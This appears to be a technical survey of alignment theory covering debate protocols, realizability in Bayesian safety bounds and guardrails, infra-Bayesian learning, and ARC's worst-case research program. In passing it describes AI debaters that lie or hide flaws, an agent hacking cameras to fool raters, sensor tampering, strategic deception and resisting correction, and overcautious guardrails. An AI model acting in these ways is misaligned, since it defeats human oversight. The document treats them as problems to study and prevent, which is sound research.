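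This protocol also needs fewer assumptions than prover-estimator debate. Its soundness is worst-case, meaning it holds for every question and any strategy Alice might use. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would have to keep retraining him as she changes. Here he only has to understand how the conclusion depends on her subclaims, without knowing whether they are true. For a majority vote, a simple program could do this. The objection by Chen and colleagues that debate needs two equally able models is therefore much weaker against this protocol.

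One remaining assumption is that people can tell whether a proposed step is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct conclusion. In the example, this assumption fails if most papers in a field share the same mistake. Another is that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim, though only usefulness depends on this.

The theorem also assumes that the human judge is an oracle that never answers at random. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, a lying Alice may lose only one debate in 1,024, so catching her with 99% confidence can take about 4,700 debates. If the judge makes a random error on one question in 1,000, an honest Alice loses about as often as a lying one, and the two can't be distinguished by their results. Taking the majority answer of three judges would reduce a 1% error rate to about 0.03% if their errors were independent, but it doesn't help if all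 three share the same misconception.

### A cost that no better proof can remove

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to optimal. Their lower bound applies to any checker, consisting of an honest Bob and the judge, that sees the structure of Alice's argument but can learn about human judgments only by asking questions. If every step has sensitivity $\rho$ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker that is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ must ask at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions. For 90% reliability with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$ levels, this is about 820.

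The proof is based on which questions the checker tends to ask. For any pattern of questions, there is a set of answers that the checker rarely looks at, and changing them would make Alice's claim false. The checker would usually not notice the change.

Cryptographers often can't tell whether a loose reduction reflects a real weakness or just a clumsy proof. Here the lower bound rules out a clumsy proof, because any protocol that beats this bound must assume more about human judgment than that people answer questions.

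Chen and colleagues assume a low-degree condition, under which a single query is enough. Databases can be converted into low-degree form, but there is no comparable way to convert human judgment.

Their other assumption, robustness to a small fraction of wrong answers, is closely related to stability. In the example with 66 supporting papers, 17 of the 99 answers must change to alter the result. A verifier who picks one of the 99 papers uniformly at random finds one of those 17 with probability 17/99, or about 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 4 for Bob's weighted choice. Chen and colleagues do not need a second debater, but they need an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice develop her argument as the debate proceeds.

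A protocol with a single AI model needs some assumption of this sort. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

### Forty-three bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) obtained a far smaller number by counting only what the judge reads. They assume that the answer is computed by a known circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs.

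For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. With $10^{12}$ gates, this is about 43 bits, 40 of which identify the gate. This bound can't be improved much, because the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input.

This is compatible with the lower bound of Li and colleagues, which also counts Bob's questions. Here the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the theorem does not count their work. Alice's transcript has $10^{12}$ entries, and Bob must find any error in it. The theorem shows that the judge's reading time need not be the obstacle. It leaves open whether real debaters could produce and check such a transcript, and whether a fuzzy question can be turned into a circuit.

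### Which assumptions have researchers tested?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran a small debate experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the debaters in this experiment could not fake the evidence or hide a flaw in a long argument.

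In Barnes's experiments with human debaters, obfuscated arguments arose without anyone planning them. Irving says that later studies of debate have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wants well-trained judges and a demanding standard, such as very high reliability, instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. They started with a model of 1 billion parameters and also tried models of 3 and 8 billion, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. Training failed in several ways:

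- Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and his estimates did not reliably improve.
- Alice's behaviour hardly changed.
- Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.
- The judge's verdicts were noisy and only weakly related to the truth.

Guan and Hou's evidence is too limited to establish their conclusion that the failures are structural and not just a matter of scale. The models were very weak by the standards of 2026, the arguments had few levels, and the longest run they describe for the 8-billion-parameter model had 120 training steps. Guan and Hou also rewarded Bob for accurate estimates, whereas in the theorem he plays directly against Alice. Since the models failed to learn even without deliberate obfuscation, the experiment is little evidence about whether the protocol would prevent obfuscation. It does show that ordinary training can fail to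 reach an equilibrium that exists in theory.

None of these experiments measured how stable honest arguments are, although the usefulness of the newer protocols depends on it. Researchers could measure this without training debaters, by collecting good arguments for true answers and calculating $\rho$ at each step. In the same comments, Jacob Pfau suggests using questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters see the proof. A debate-based safety case would need evidence of this kind, along with the exploration guarantees and good human input that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists.

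### The theorems compared

In the table, $T$ is the number of steps in a fully written argument, $q$ is the number of subclaims per step, $d$ is the number of levels, and $n$ is the length of the question. The resource bounds omit constant factors, except in the row on circuits.

| Protocol | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, Irving and colleagues | Debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally | Correct answers to all PSPACE questions | Polynomially many statements |
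| Doubly-efficient debate with fixed human answers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full | The honest debater always wins | One judgment, and about $T\log T$ steps for the debaters |
| Doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The same, and the computation is $K$-Lipschitz | The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 | $K^2$ judgments |
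| Prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | For safety, Bob is near his best response and has similar abilities to Alice. For usefulness, arguments are $\rho$-stable and Alice can answer every subclaim | Correct answers to most questions, on average over a distribution | About $\rho^d$ debates for a training signal, with a bound on Bob's computation that is exponential in $q$ |
| Sensitivity-based debate, Li and colleagues | For safety, people can recognize valid steps and never answer at random. For usefulness, $\rho$ stays below the limit and Alice can answer every subclaim | An honest Alice always wins, and each debate catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ | $\rho^d\log n$ debates, with a lower bound of order $\rho^d$ questions for any black-box protocol |
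| Debate about a circuit with $s$ gates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Debaters have unlimited computing power, and everyone knows the circuit | The honest debater always wins | $\log_2 s + 3$ bits read, from a transcript with $s$ entries |
| One AI model and a robust computation, Chen and colleagues | The result survives changes to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers, and cheaters have limited computing power | The verifier rarely accepts a false claim | $1/\varepsilon$ judgments |
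| One AI model and a low-degree oracle, Chen and colleagues | The answers follow a low-degree polynomial, and cheaters have limited computing power | The verifier rarely accepts a false claim | One query |

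## What do safety guarantees lose when the truth may lie outside the learner's hypotheses?

The theorems on debate concern AI models that answer questions. Other safety theorems concern agents, which act in the world while still learning about it. Many of these theorems show that an agent will probably avoid disaster if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. This condition is the realizability assumption from learning theory, but it is much harder to satisfy for an agent.

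A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight and updates the weights as it makes observations. Realizability means that the true hypothesis starts with a weight $w$ above zero. The hypothesis may describe the agent's environment or a human whom the agent imitates. The bounds also depend on the size of $w$.

### An agent smaller than its world

An agent's computer is a small part of the world it has to predict. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world is computationally far more complex than the agent. A household robot may predict quite well how a cup will fall, but none of the hypotheses it can run will give correct probabilities for what the people in the house do next.

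Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy takes at most a second to compute. To do well against all such strategies, Bob may have to simulate many of them, which would take longer than a second and make Alice's assumption about him false. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe this as the grain-of-truth problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Nobody has yet found a general and natural class of strategies that includes one that learns to do well against every strategy in the class.

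One response is to enlarge the class to include every world-model that a computer program can represent, as Cohen and Hutter (2020) suggest in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. There are infinitely many such models, but they can be listed, so each can be given a weight above zero, with shorter programs getting more. They consider realizability innocuous for a class this large. However, no computer can run an agent that weighs all these programs exactly, so a world containing a second such agent is outside the class.

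### Three guarantees and how $w$ enters them

Three papers with overlapping authors rely on the same fact about Bayesian updating. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its weight never falls below $\delta w$. The inverse of the weight behaves like a share price that does not rise on average. Such a price has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, since otherwise investors could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that level. An agent that takes all sufficiently plausible hypotheses seriously will therefore probably never discard the truth.

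Cohen and Hutter's agent lists the most probable world-models until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total weight, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across the list. If a human mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every option looks worthless in the worst case, the agent may let the mentor choose the action.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time without the mentor is at most

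$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}.$$

The proof uses a false world-model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The two models make the same predictions before $E$, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, $c_E$, until then. As long as the false model is on the list, causing $E$ looks worthless to the agent, so it does something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe $E$, but the class must include models that can detect it.

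The agent also eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. In a fully general environment, no such bound on lost reward is possible, because some mistakes cannot be undone.

The second guarantee covers an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) assume that the demonstrator's true policy is in the class. The imitator keeps a shortlist of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help. If one model assigns 70% to turning left and 30% to turning right, and another assigns 50% to each, the imitator turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time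 and asks for help 20% of the time.

A model is on the shortlist if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all more probable models. The true model stays on the list forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \leq \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

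The sum is finite, so requests for help become rare. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, as long as the true model is on the list, events the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts.

They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The class had 531,441 models, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the first bound puts the chance of ever losing the true model at about 5 in a billion at most. The second bound is vacuous at this size, even though the method works, because it is about $2\times10^{50}$ and the sum of 32,768 cubed probabilities can't exceed 32,768.

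### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to design a guardrail, a program that blocks actions that may be too dangerous. They compare it to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The highest risk any member predicts is never below the true risk, whereas the average of their predictions could be too low even when the correct member warns of danger.

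Let $P_i$ be the current weight of theory $i$ and $h_i$ the probability of harm that it predicts for an action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm is at all times at most

$$\max_i \frac{P_i\,h_i}{\delta\,w}.$$

If $w$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, dividing by $\delta w$ multiplies the risk estimate by 2,000, so an action whose largest $P_i h_i$ is 0.1% gets a bound of 200%. A sharper version uses a shortlist of theories like the imitator's. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, then with the same confidence, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk predicted by any theory on the list. This bound can't exceed 100%, but finding all the theories on the list may be much harder than estimating the average prediction.

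Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent with ten actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The theorem therefore gives 95% confidence only where the guardrail is least useful, even though realizability holds by construction in this problem.

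The shortlist also offers some protection against sensor tampering. Harm may be defined in one theory as what really happens, and in another as whatever a sensor records. The data cannot distinguish the two theories until the sensor first fails, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both on the list. If tampering counts as harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But after a successful attempt, the data will favour the second theory, which is wrong.

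### A truth that takes 1,000 bits to describe

Suppose describing the truth takes 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text. If each bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, the truth's prior weight $w$ is $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$.

An agent that only has to make good predictions on average can do so even if it gives the true hypothesis a very small weight $w$. It can average the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their plausibility. This average gives any series of observations at least $w$ times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, so the agent's total log loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long the series is. For $w = 2^{-1000}$, this bound is about 693, which is less than 0.001 per prediction over a million predictions.

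The table compares this with the three safety guarantees. It assumes 99% confidence and, for the imitator, two possible actions.

| Quantity | How it depends on $w$ | Value for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total extra loss from averaging all hypotheses | At most $\ln(1/w)$ | 693 |
| Number by which the first harm bound multiplies $P_i h_i$ | $100/w$ | About $10^{303}$ |
| Share of the weight that the pessimistic agent may ignore | $0.01\,c_E\,w$ | About $10^{-303}$, if $c_E$ is close to 1 |
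| Bound on the imitator's sum of cubed query probabilities | About $5\times10^7/w^4$ | About $10^{1212}$ |

The same assumption thus supports one usable bound and three useless ones, partly because the theorems guarantee different things. The logarithmic bound limits the total error on observations the agent makes, but an agent can predict these very well and still be wrong about an action that nobody has tried. The safety theorems require the truth to be on the shortlist from the first step. If $2^{1000}$ hypotheses start with equal weight, a shortlist that contains the truth with 99% confidence must include about 99% of them, and some of those will predict disaster from almost any action.

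Some of the remaining loss may come from the proofs. Bengio and colleagues show that their bound on how far the truth's weight can fall is tight, but Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the imitator's bound has to grow with the fourth power of $1/w$.

Both papers by Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the human act first, so that the true hypothesis gains weight before the agent takes over. If each observation eliminates half of the remaining weight, 1,000 observations are enough to raise the true hypothesis's weight from $2^{-1000}$ to nearly 1. In a bad case, each observation eliminates only one of many similar hypotheses, and its weight grows very slowly.

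This remedy cannot improve $c_E$, because no observation before the catastrophe distinguishes the true model from the one that predicts zero reward afterward. If describing the catastrophe takes another 100 bits, $c_E$ is about $2^{-100}$. To keep the risk below 1%, even an agent that knows everything else about the world must ignore no more than about $10^{-32}$ of the weight.

### When the truth is missing

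If $w$ is zero, none of the three theorems gives a guarantee. Bengio and colleagues note that if observations are independent, the weight then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is the average extra log loss from using a theory instead of the truth. But rare accidents contribute little to this average.

For example, suppose a factory has an accident in 1 out of 10,000 operations, and a guardrail compares two theories. Theory A has the correct accident rate but predicts ordinary sensor readings slightly badly, which adds 0.01 units to its log loss per operation. Theory B predicts the readings perfectly but puts the accident rate at 1 in 10 million, which adds only about 0.0006 units per operation. After 10,000 operations, the data will typically favour B by a factor of around $10^{40}$. By then, A has long been off any realistic shortlist, and the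 guardrail underestimates the risk by a factor of 1,000.

### Later work on the Bayesian approach

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states. Under standard assumptions of online learning, both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some mistakes are irreversible. Cohen and Hutter's agent lacks this kind of rate, but Plaut et al.'s agent needs to know which states are similar.

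*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training a model to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. The paper's theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded answers are still dangerous. The theorem assumes, among other things, that dangerous predictors are rare at the start of training.

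The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's predictions, not by what would really happen, so its bound does not need realizability but is also weaker. Bengio and colleagues accept that this posterior can be wrong if the hypotheses are badly specified, there is too little data or the prior is poor. Any conclusion about real harm therefore needs a separate assumption that the posterior predicts the relevant dangers.

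### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A learner that only makes predictions can drop realizability and still do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, though it needs more examples. This works much less well for agents. Kosoy and Pathak note that for bandit problems, the bounds in such guarantees grow with the square root of the number of policies, which is about $10^{150}$ for $2^{1000}$ policies. For infinite classes of policies, the guarantee may be impossible.

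Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis describes only some features of the world. A hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for the result of an action, called a credal set, rather than a single distribution. The agent assumes that at least one of its hypotheses is true and prepares for the worst case that hypothesis allows.

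In an example from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a program sets the traffic lights in a small town every day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total and allows any split. The program learns the total and looks for settings that keep waiting times low even for the worst split.

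The value of an action is the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for it. If $V$ is the value of the best action, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$TV - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. The environment can respond differently each time, even in ways that exploit the agent's past behaviour, as long as it stays within the description.

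### The regret bounds

The table below lists the main upper bounds, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the geometry of the problem. In the bandit problems, linear equations connect the action with the average outcome, and $D$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space. The third row covers tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, which the agent repeats $T$ times from the same starting point.

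| Result | Problem | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear bandits | $D^2\sqrt T$ | Not analysed |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear bandits | $D\sqrt T$ | No efficient algorithm given |
| Appel and Kosoy | Repeated tasks with several steps | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ | No efficient algorithm given |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear bandits whose actions and outcomes each form a ball | $\sqrt T$, times a polynomial in the dimensions | Polynomial time |

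Ordinary linear bandits, in which each action has a fixed average reward, are a special case. Their worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, so the weaker assumption does not worsen the growth rate. Kosoy also proves a logarithmic bound for problems where a fixed gap separates the relevant hypotheses.

The number of hypotheses need not be an obstacle either. Appel and Kosoy estimate the environment with a simulated betting market that has one bettor for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor tends to profit whenever the market's prediction falls outside the range the hypothesis allows. No bettor can win more than all the money, which limits the market's total error. For a finite class of $N$ hypotheses, the limit is $\ln(2N/\delta)$. With $2^{1000}$ hypotheses and 99% confidence, this is about 698, close to the 693 for the Bayesian average.

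### What the weaker assumption costs

Safety guarantees lose mainly in their standard of comparison, which becomes the best average reward the agent can guarantee. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.6, and the agent knows only that action B's average reward is between 0.3 and 0.9. The best average it can guarantee is 0.6. If B in fact always gives 0.9, an agent that chooses A for a million rounds misses out on a total reward of 300,000 but has no regret by this standard. An agent that could assume a fixed average for B would be expected to find the better action.

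Kosoy's bounds also rely on the partial descriptions being equations, such as "the average total is 0.7". In one family of problems that comes close to using inequalities instead, regret must grow at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is now the dimension of the space of actions. For $D=101$, the exponent is 0.98, so the agent hardly improves with experience. This is a serious limitation if safety requirements have the form "the risk is at most 1%".

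### Are partial hypotheses too cautious?

Planning for the worst case can make an agent too cautious to be useful. Appel and Kosoy address this by allowing several partial descriptions to be true at once and requiring an agent with low regret to do well by the standard of each. In the example, the designer could add the hypothesis that B pays at least 0.9. If this is true, the agent's average reward must approach 0.9, and if it is false, the guarantee of 0.6 still holds. Adding hypotheses raises the limit on the market's error only logarithmically, but it may make choosing an action harder.

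At the other extreme, a hypothesis under which anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. The agent thus gets the best guarantee that any true hypothesis in its class provides, without knowing in advance which hypotheses are true. Overcaution also occurs outside infra-Bayesianism. The shortlist guardrail of Bengio and colleagues blocked almost everything at its safest settings.

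### Are they too costly to compute?

Kosoy and Pathak have partly answered the objection about cost. Their learner uses an ellipsoid to record which combinations of action and average outcome look possible. It scores each action by its worst outcome, using a penalty to make outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less, and plays the action with the best score. When the average outcome strays too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Over $T$ rounds, this can happen only about $\log T$ times, and each enlargement adds about $\sqrt T$ to the regret. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, this reduces the leading factor from 10,000 to 1,000.

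Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Unless P = NP, no efficient learner exists for these versions. Even an oracle that finds the best action for any known hypothesis would not always make learning easy. But exact Bayesian agents with rich hypothesis classes are intractable too, so intractability gives little reason to prefer realizability.

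### Can realizability be relaxed instead?

The objection to realizability is that guarantees that depend on it may never apply to a real agent. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is infeasible in many contexts, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely causes a bad event, the imitator may rarely cause it either. Nobody has proved this in their setting, and the factory example shows that the definition of "best" would have to give enough weight to rare events.

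Bengio and colleagues (2024) list partial theories as an open problem and compare them to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such theories might remove the need for a single hypothesis that is right about everything. This is close to the infra-Bayesian idea, so the two approaches differ more in which problem to solve first than in their goals.

Infra-Bayesian bandit theorems do not yet solve Cohen and Hutter's original problem. These learners find good actions by trying those that look promising. With rewards between 0 and 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds still allows hundreds of disastrous rounds. That is acceptable for traffic lights, but not if the first disaster is permanent. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2019 theorem by Kosoy that uses a mentor's help to bound regret when mistakes can be irreversible, but it assumes that the truth is in a finite set of models.

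## Should alignment theory assume the worst about the model?

Theorems about agents assume that designers have built the agent the theorem describes. But developers train large neural networks instead of writing their algorithms, and nobody knows in detail what training produces. A theorist therefore has to assume something about the trained model. The weakest assumption is to suppose almost nothing about the model and prepare for the worst.

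### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, defended assuming the worst about the model in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to prevent egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. Whether most proposed methods would work depends on what neural networks learn and how they generalize. Christiano looks for a training algorithm that would work however those facts turn out and that costs little more than ordinary training.

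He alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for any plausible story in which it fails. In one proposal, a model predicts what cameras will show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the model captures more about the world than the raters understand, so the system finds a plan that hacks the cameras to show a false scene that the raters like.

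In the next proposal, AI assistants help the raters, as in debate. But the model may have gained its knowledge through a huge search over physical theories that no assistant can retrace. In that case, the assistants can't tell the raters what is happening off camera.

Christiano works out the stories in more detail when every algorithm seems to fail and he can't think of a new one. One story required a computer to simulate, atom by atom, a world that contained the computer. That is impossible, but a more realistic version of the story remained plausible. He considers adding an assumption about the world to rule out a story only at this stage, because doing so weakens the result.

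Christiano gives three reasons why the worst case may be easier to work on:

- Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often much quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice.
- An algorithm that must work in every case must also work in simple, extreme cases, which are easier to reason about.
- An algorithm that survives a wide range of stories has a good chance of working on future AI systems, even if nobody can predict their design.

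In 2021 he saw a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story, though he did not expect a proof of safety. If the search failed, he expected it to reveal simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable.

### Objections to the method

A commenter on the essay called the first reason misleading, because success means ruling out every story, which seems to require understanding how the algorithm behaves. Christiano replied that researchers can iterate quickly until stories become hard to find, and that they were still a long way from that point. His reply justifies using the method to discard bad proposals. But if an algorithm survives, the only evidence for it is that attacks on it have failed, as with a cryptographic assumption.

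Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is good enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He also responded to the objection that one can always say designers don't fully control what a model learns, which would count against every algorithm. He said he adds details about what the model has learned and why this leads to disaster until the story either contradicts something he knows or seems solid. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. Two theorists could therefore judge the same algorithm differently, which is less likely with a theorem that lists its assumptions.

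Wei Dai asked Christiano why the record of cryptography did not make him more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe a possible attack on a practical system in advance, and that people don't give security much priority. He accepted that concrete cases of subtle errors might change his mind. The attack on SIKE fits his account only partly, because there had been a warning but the scheme's designers missed the attack.

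### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's later work focuses more on explaining what a trained network does than on proposing training algorithms. Other programs would use these explanations to predict the network's behaviour, so people would not need to understand them. The plan assumes that such explanations exist.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to state that assumption precisely. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

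The formal version is about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never send two inputs to the same output. Each circuit turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and if the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output. The chance that none of them does is about

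$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, this is about $10^{-445}$. A circuit with property $P$ therefore presumably has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier, given a circuit and a string of advice, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
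- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could check this well enough by testing the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation.

The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker. If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none.

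For any formula on $n$ bits, one can build a reversible circuit that reads those bits from its input. The circuit leaves its last $n$ bits unchanged if the bits it reads satisfy the formula, and flips them otherwise. It has property $P$ exactly when the formula has no solution, so advice for a perfect verifier would prove that no solution exists. The 99% version lets the verifier wrongly accept such circuits, because they are a tiny share of random circuits.

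ARC says it might change direction if the conjecture were false. But by Naor's standard for cryptographic assumptions, the conjecture is very hard to refute. NP = coNP implies it, so a disproof would show that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. ARC also doubts that the conjecture can be proved, since it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

### The matching sampling principle

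The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets a goal that is easier to measure. Suppose developers want to know how often a model would cause a catastrophe. They can run it on random inputs, but this is a poor way to measure rare events. If a catastrophe needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see one. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million inputs in total.

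The matching sampling principle is that every network architecture has an estimator that can do at least as well as sampling. For any setting of the network's weights, there is some advice about its structure, at most proportional in length to the weights, with which the estimator meets three conditions for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

- It takes about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, or less.
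- Its mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output, which is what averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs achieves.
- It is mechanistic.

In ARC's first version, the advice could have contained the answer. The current version gives the network a second input, called the context, and averages the error over random contexts, so the same advice has to help with many questions.

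"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so nobody can yet prove or refute the full principle. Informally, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, and a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1. With $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, correcting the structural estimate only for the tested inputs. This caution is useful against a model that behaves well whenever developers test it.

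The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026, gives an average-case version in which the estimator only has to match sampling on average over random instances of an architecture.

### What random weights make possible

ARC has proved results of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the weights are independent Gaussians and the inputs are Gaussian. It also assumes that the number of layers stays constant as the width $n$ grows, and that the fixed functions are polynomials.

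One run of such a network takes about $n^2$ operations, so sampling takes about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. The new estimator takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$, as long as $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$. Ignoring constants, a network of width 1,000 would need about a thousandth as many operations with the new estimator as with sampling.

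The estimator works out how the values in each layer are distributed without running the network. In a wide random network these distributions are close to Gaussian, and the estimator describes them with statistics called cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones are zero for an exact Gaussian. Starting from the inputs, the estimator calculates each layer's cumulants up to some order $K$ from those of the layer before. Its mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$.

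Wu and colleagues also tested it on networks of width 256 with the ReLU function, which the theorems don't cover. With two hidden layers, its best versions were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. With four, they were 10 to 100 times as accurate. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling at $K = 4$. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling, even where it needs less arithmetic.

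The estimator's advantage over sampling is greater for rare events. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,700. The estimator's relative error was still under 30% for events about 100 times rarer than that.

### What random weights leave out

The assumption about the weights is certainly true for an untrained network, because developers draw the weights at random, but training makes it false. The method works because a random network departs from Gaussian behaviour mainly in simple ways, whereas training can make particular complicated correlations important.

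Network size is not the main difficulty. The random networks with four hidden layers have 327,680 weights. *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with only 432 parameters, yet ARC says that matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

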